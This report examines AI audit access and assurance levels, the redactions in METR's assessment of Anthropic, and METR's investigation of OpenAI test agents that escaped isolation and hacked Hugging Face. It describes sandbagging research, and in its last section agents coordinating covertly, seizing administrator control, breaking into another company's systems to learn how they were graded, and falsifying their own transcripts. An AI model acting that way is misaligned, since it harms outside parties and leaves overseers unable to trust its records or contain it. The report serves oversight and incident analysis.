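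An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good as one that could only ask questions at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated material into the training removed most of the trace. A fault that develops gradually during the main training of a commercial model may leave no such trace, so experiments with planted faults could exaggerate the value of access to a model's internals. The investigators in *AuditBench* also had the advantage of knowing that every model had something to find.

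In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find. The team in the sandbagging contest trained its models to defeat the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, whereas most faults probably arise by accident. A model that chooses to underperform without being trained to may also reveal its plan in its written reasoning. The trained models did not need to reason about underperforming, so the auditors could not catch them that way. Taylor and colleagues point out, however, that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might adapt to the audit or resist the training that restored their models' abilities.

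Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in January 2026. A person working with an AI auditor identified three models that the company had trained to sabotage its work, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the company had not trained those three to hide, so the exercise is better evidence about detecting obvious faults than concealed ones.

### Levels of assurance

Regulators and customers need to know how much confidence an audit deserves, and the access behind it is only part of the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

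| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on the company's information and mostly assess particular systems | Proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
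| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The experiments support this caution about the upper levels. In the falsification task, even a probe with access to every layer often failed to detect when the developer had swapped an answer, although the swap was a simple trick and the model was tiny.

However, a single level for the whole audit could mislead readers. An auditor might have strong evidence that a model treats men and women alike but weak evidence that it does not hide its abilities. Stating the confidence in each finding would be more useful. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and automatically withdraw a conclusion when a key condition no longer holds. This would help when a model changes after its evaluation.

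### The risk of theft

The main objection to deep access is that a model could leak through any outsider who is given access, and nobody can recall it once people have copied it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts on how much each kind of access contributes to particular security risks. Some of their ratings are:

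| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium |

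These are expert judgements, which the researchers call indicative. But they show that ordinary queries also carry risks, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model.

The categories are too broad to decide what access an auditor should get. "Reading the model's internals" includes both receiving the activations of one layer and receiving a complete set of weights. The lie detector needed only the activations, which a company can supply without letting anyone copy the model. The training that exposed hidden abilities counts as changing the model's internals, the most dangerous kind of access. But the auditor could supply the training examples and let the company train a temporary copy on its own computers. The auditor would then need a way to check that the company had done so.

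There are several ways to give auditors access while limiting the chance of theft:

- **Secure rooms.** Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer inspection on the developer's premises, because the weights never leave. They doubt that governments could make this compulsory across borders, since states may suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no international body oversees AI. Voluntary visits are possible now.
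- **Supervised queries.** The auditor works remotely through an interface that permits only certain operations, while the developer limits how much data can leave. Strict limits make theft harder, but they can also rule out the test that would have found the fault.
- **Secure hardware.** A protected part of a computer runs the audit so that not even the machine's operator can see the data. In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought this promising but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters.
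- **Contracts.** The auditor agrees to keep secrets, delete data, report breaches and accept an end date for access. Penalties may deter a dishonest auditor, but they do not stop a hacker who steals an honest one's password.

These protections work best together. A contract gives the company a remedy if an auditor misuses what they saw in a secure room, and passwords that expire automatically limit the damage if someone later steals them. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality terms should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

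Supervising auditors can also weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log auditors' sessions and review their queries for signs of theft, but those logs could reveal the tests to the developer. The European Commission can avoid this problem by having such logging switched off. One compromise would be for an independent security team to hold the logs and show the developer only suspicious activity.

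### Setting an access requirement

A regulator can use these experiments to decide which kind of access to request for each question. If it suspects discrimination, it should first secure enough queries and suitable test data. If it doubts that a company is reporting the model's real answers, it needs to see inside the model. To find out whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities, it should ask for training access or for the company to train the model under supervision. Where a company has a good reason to refuse one kind of access, the regulator may be able to accept more data instead, though the lie-detection results show that this substitution does not always work.

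The experiments do not establish a minimum number of queries or layers that a law could require. The right amount of access differed between Mistral and Gemma even for the same task, and several of the studies used versions of Llama 3.3, which is far less capable than the frontier models of late 2026. None of the researchers compared what auditors learn from models with what they learn from interviews, internal documents or a company's own summary. Evidence from real audits with deep access, such as METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, is still scarce.

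A detector that scores well in an experiment can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and one reply in 100 is a lie. Among 10,000 replies, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. A regulator could use such a detector to choose which replies to investigate, but could not treat a flag as proof that a model lied.

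An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the auditors may have lacked the access they needed. A regulator could test whether the access was sufficient by having the developer prepare several copies of the model, some with a planted fault, and give them to the auditors without saying which is which. If the auditors miss the planted faults, their failure to find a real one is weak evidence that the model is sound, and the regulator has a specific reason to demand more access.

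## Anthropic's risk reports and the evidence METR could not publish

Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a UK House of Commons committee asked for the full text, Anthropic refused.

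### The private and public versions

In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It produced one in February 2026 and another in August. METR read a private version of the August report, while the public got a redacted one. The public version has 186 pages and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary published the day after the report's release.

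The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of how the company argues. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides its case into eight claims, and the core of it is roughly this:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
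3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. If a model did have this hidden fault, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The argument has the form of a safety case, so a reviewer can challenge each step separately. For example, if models can hide their abilities, the tests supporting the other claims are much weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limits of its argument, along with the chance that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment, though that review provides little independent evidence that Claude is safe.

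The blog commentary reports that two of the four risk ratings went up in August, though none rose above "low". The rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons changed after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in a safety filter for eleven months. According to the commentary, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but METR gives Anthropic's February conclusion as "very low", so this rating may have risen too.

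### METR's reviews in May and October

Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also shared an unredacted report when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor the company's weaker models were at all likely to cause a catastrophe by taking over research in any field. METR agreed but considered the report's evidence inadequate.

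Part of that evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected more seriously to the argument itself, because Anthropic had considered only the danger if AI took over research completely, and AI could substantially speed up research and add to the danger well before then.

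Based only on what Anthropic presented, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests had found the model incapable in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. The lack of such reports is reassuring, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model. In response to the review, Anthropic prepared changes to its report, and METR published a second review of the changes.

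METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. The report still relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the full survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have left this material out. A reader who looks only for redactions could therefore overestimate how much of the evidence is public.

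The next review had stricter publication terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the private August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. While Anthropic reviewed the text, METR changed minor points such as wording but no conclusions. The review gives little sign that the veto power influenced what METR wrote in the first place, though even an unused veto can have that effect.

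METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. A judgment based on limited abilities also stops holding as the models improve, so it mattered how fast they were improving, which was METR's next question.

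### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on staffing, AI use and benchmarks (standard tests of ability). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR that also lists measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power spent on each stage, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

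Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

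The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could start using them. METR's central estimate is that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7.

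| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider because it also reflects the choice of models and the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks varies. Brinsa notes that most of these alternative choices and assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the true figure were 1.1 times, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later rise look larger. Anthropic's newest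 models also score so well on many benchmarks that these can no longer reliably measure further progress.

METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR's overall judgement also used the redacted evidence, and its team was not unanimous.

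Before attributing the acceleration to AI, METR had to consider other causes. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace had doubled, then by simple arithmetic AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

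Anthropic's staff thought AI had made them far more productive than that. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company's models would not improve 12 times faster. For example, if an experiment takes two days to program and eight days to run, and AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the whole experiment still takes just over eight days, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

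### The evidence behind the redactions

METR's public *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

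METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items METR could not discuss as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability out of the same computing power, is an obvious place to look once METR has ruled out faster growth in computing power. According to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. This may be the most worrying finding in the assessment, and readers can check very little of the evidence for it.

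Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, because it relied most on evidence that readers cannot see. That is plausible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to read it. Another expert with the same files might therefore have reached a different estimate. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

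Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions for commercial and competitive reasons, to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The reason is stronger for some of the evidence than for the rest. A rival that learned which training change had saved Anthropic the most computing power could copy it, and one that learned where Anthropic was stuck could avoid the same dead end. If faster AI progress is dangerous, withholding such details could also make the public safer. But rivals would probably learn much less from a rounded figure for how quickly algorithms had improved than from the methods behind it. Anthropic made the redactions alone, so nobody outside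 the company could insist on a compromise such as publishing a rounded figure.

The subject of an investigation probably affects how much a company wants to redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A study of how fast a company improves its models is much closer to the secrets that give the company an advantage.

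Anthropic also limited what METR could study. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and its report contains no finding on the division. Under the auditing rule that Brundage and colleagues propose, dropping the check would count against Anthropic unless it had an adequate justification.

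### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A public version can give readers less information than a private one even without redactions. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private report, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

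The public wording rules out everything from two upwards and leaves open everything below:

| If AI speeds up research by a factor of | Work that took a year now takes | Is "not yet by a factor of 2" true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 months | Yes |
| 1.5 | 8 months | Yes |
| 1.97 | 6.1 months | Yes |
| 2 | 6 months | No |
| 2.2 | 5.5 months | No |

Over six months, a factor of 1.97 differs from a factor of 2 by about three days, far less than anyone could measure with these methods, and from a factor of 1.2 by almost four months. METR therefore suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

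The sentence stated as fact something Anthropic privately considered uncertain. It did match Anthropic's central estimate, and METR's later figures do not clearly contradict it, since on the simple sum above AI's own contribution was still about 1.8 in October. But Anthropic could have written "probably a little under two, and possibly more" without revealing any method. Mowshowitz reports that the safety document for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which is more useful to a reader because it rules out the small values.

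The exact figure also matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. After reading the assessment and the policy, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz).

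That review came out 16 weeks after the date it assessed. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace, the public could not read METR's doubts until the company had made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

### What evaluators may see and publish

METR's reviews of the two risk reports gave it different amounts of access, and more access did not always bring more freedom to publish:

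| METR's work | Access | Secrecy terms and their use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May review of automated research | February report and some non-public material | No specific redactions for METR to comment on, but much unpublished evidence | Risk very low, evidence inadequate |
| 20 October review of misalignment | Private August report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither | Risk probably low, report far from adequate |
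| 5 November review of automated research | Private August report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR described every redaction important to its conclusions | Risk low in July, early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| 5 November assessment of acceleration | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the key evidence | Models improving about twice as fast |

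The October reviewers saw much less than the November team and published their work without redactions, even though Anthropic could have stopped them. They mostly criticised an argument Anthropic had written, which they could do without revealing its data. The November team had to produce its own estimate from Anthropic's data.

Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. It had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues began work before the announcement and did not have this access.

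The comparison with bank examiners fits METR's access better than its authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can demand records and order changes, and a bank cannot simply drop a check that its examiner had planned. METR depends on the company's consent. "Narrow" redactions are also hard to reconcile with an assessment, published three weeks later, that lacked most of its key evidence. That project had started in August, so its terms, which METR described as covering any non-public information, may have been broader.

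OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations that test AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How much they see | Similar to an employee | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
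| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

OpenAI's arrangement uses four assessors, so if one is too friendly to the company, the others may notice, provided that their agreed scopes overlap. METR's broader access at Anthropic lets it follow an unexpected lead from one department to another, which an agreed scope could prevent. Both companies still control confidential evidence, and a requested delay could matter a good deal when models change within weeks.

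### The House of Commons committee's letters

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already investigating AI safety when METR's assessment appeared. It had opened the inquiry on 13 October by taking evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of four AI companies, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

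On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked Anthropic to respond by 4 December with either the complete report or an explanation of each redaction.

Anthropic replied on the last day but did neither. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. She gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic therefore would not provide the report or the omitted information. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off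 that the company was still assessing.

White also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and that week had proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. This makes the refusal harder to defend, because enforcing such a limit requires measuring how fast the systems improve, and Anthropic was withholding from legislators the best available evidence on how to do that.

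Byrne replied the same day in a second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. Neither side had published a further reply by 5 December.

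Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse than his first. Anthropic's stated concern is what competitors could learn, and the committee is not a competitor. The company could still argue that each additional reader increases the chance of a leak, or that members of Parliament would need technical help to interpret the data. But the committee could read the report in a secure room, or appoint a specialist to read it and advise members. White had mentioned Anthropic's work with the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff could probably do this.

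In other cases, outsiders had a stronger right to see the secret information. CK's credit bureau could not keep its secrets from an authority or court, and the European Commission can make a company justify each redaction. Even SB 53 requires California's developers to justify redactions, but only in the safety documents they publish themselves, and METR wrote this one. Byrne's letter of 4 December was a request, with no threat to compel Anthropic. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested.

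### Should the evidence be public?

Confidential access would satisfy the committee, but it would not help other scientists judge METR's estimate. Writing for herself and not for METR, Cotra (2026) had argued for public evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* six weeks before the assessment appeared. She thinks outsiders cannot simply verify what companies claim, because researchers know too little about how humans might lose control of AI. The claims are too vague to check, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. She therefore wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their scientific judgement.

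She expects three benefits. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety work to copy it, which is difficult to do privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

Anthropic's redactions interfere with all three, but the benefit to other companies is the most awkward. Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, but Anthropic redacted this evidence to prevent that. The two aims are compatible where the evidence concerns safety practices. If Anthropic published how well its monitoring catches a misbehaving model, rivals could improve their own monitoring without training stronger models any sooner. But with evidence on what speeds up research, the details that would let outsiders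 check METR's estimate might also help a rival go faster.

Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property makes complete transparency impossible. She says METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident came fairly close, although the report omitted the prompts and code behind its analysis. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The November assessment falls well short of this standard because Anthropic removed much of what a reader would need to form an independent view.

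If evaluators insisted on publishing everything, companies might show them less. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Had METR seen less, the public might not have learned even the rough figure of two. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published otherwise.

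Anthropic could have kept its methods secret and still published more. It could give rounded growth rates for the redacted measures, or release the figures a year later, when they would be less useful to rivals. It could also let a second evaluator read the same evidence and publish a separate estimate. If that estimate were also close to two, readers would have much more reason to trust METR's judgement. If it were 1.2, they would know that the redacted evidence could support a very different conclusion.

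## The logs of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

Ten weeks before its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, METR published a report on OpenAI with far fewer redactions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Investigators used the records to work out how many agents took part, how they cooperated and what reasons they gave. But OpenAI held most of the records, which had gaps and some falsified entries.

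### Two companies' records

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The company could tell from this log that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on.

OpenAI began investigating after an alert on its own systems on 19 July. According to its technical report, the two companies compared records the next day. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had used. It matched about 17,600 actions with its own platform's records, according to a timeline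 quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Record | Held by | Contents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's actions and written reasoning | Missing passages, no exact times for most actions, some falsified entries |
| Messages between agents | OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere and later gained control of the system holding the messages |
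| System logs and alerts | OpenAI | Unusual network activity, outages, new administrator accounts | Staff did not connect the early warnings |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | What the intruder did on its systems | Did not identify the model |

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They agreed on seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation, and whether the test itself had contributed.

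OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The Redwood investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), lists what the agreement excluded: how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and how OpenAI investigated it and planned to prevent another.

The investigators read unredacted transcripts and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They had to ask OpenAI for each set of data, and they could not query the unreleased research model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had cut off access to it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

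OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Citing intellectual property, it limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others, and it removed details of how it had trained the model. METR wrote that, except where its report said so, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR got a much better result than it had at Anthropic, although the two companies had similar rights to redact. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account and did not check its claims.

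METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could refuse access next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

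### Checking for missing transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could not tell from these how many others the search had missed. On the second visit, METR took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and METR found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search. After repeating the test on a larger sample, it estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

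OpenAI then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts by searching for every agent that had used the main message board. METR repeated its test with 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. A standard confidence interval for the true share, based on 99 out of 100, runs from about 95% to almost 100%. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

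With the fuller set, METR could trace how the agents' joint projects developed, and it found that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. It would have missed this if it had stopped after the second visit. METR could measure what was missing only because it had two separate records of the same events.

### How many agents, and why they did it

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on the research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Hugging Face's timeline refers to the intruder in the singular, as "the agent". Hugging Face's logs recorded the actions, but METR needed OpenAI's transcripts to count the agents.

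Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to the hacking test, but METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that most of them mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. These agents had found another way to produce the right answers, but thought an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not using that check.

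METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, including these:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
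| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly looking for information about the grader, and about 30 for solutions or other attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's explanation was therefore incomplete rather than wrong.

### What remains uncertain

The transcripts are strong evidence of the reasoning that agents wrote before they acted. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. But the reasoning an agent wrote may not be what caused it to act. An investigator could test this by running the model again and telling it, for example, that no grader would read the transcript. METR could not do this because it had no access to the research model.

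At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had falsified. A transcript might show one command when the computer had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were apparently trying to fool the grader rather than people. METR thought it would have noticed some intermediate cases if agents had gone on to more serious forgery, but it could not rule out such forgery.

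The message record has a similar problem because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the system that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. It thought significant alteration was unlikely, but had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

Most actions in the transcripts had no exact time, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the date or received a dated reply. When METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and the test over-represented passages with many known times. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack grew over several days, but not always to establish which agent discovered something first. METR could not explain why a large group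 of agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

METR's team of three could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, and in one case it described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the model was lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check. Hugging Face analysed its own log with an openly available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data.

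### The warnings before July

According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert followed on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents taking the same hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some security changes and resumed the tests on 7 July. It says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood why the message board mattered.

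OpenAI therefore had useful records well before the break-in, but did not act on them in time. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. METR could not investigate those decisions, and it saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told METR that replacing the server had erased the earlier messages from the board. But OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage, so another investigator may still be able to recover the messages.

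OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped training it and its derivatives. It also extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened, and METR's agreement did not let it assess the fix.

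### Who has demanded answers

California's SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The definition can therefore exclude a case where a model escapes a test and harms another company's systems.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks what the incident means for the UK's AI safety framework, what reporting rules apply and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. She does not ask for the logs, and OpenAI did not have to answer because she addressed the letter to the government.

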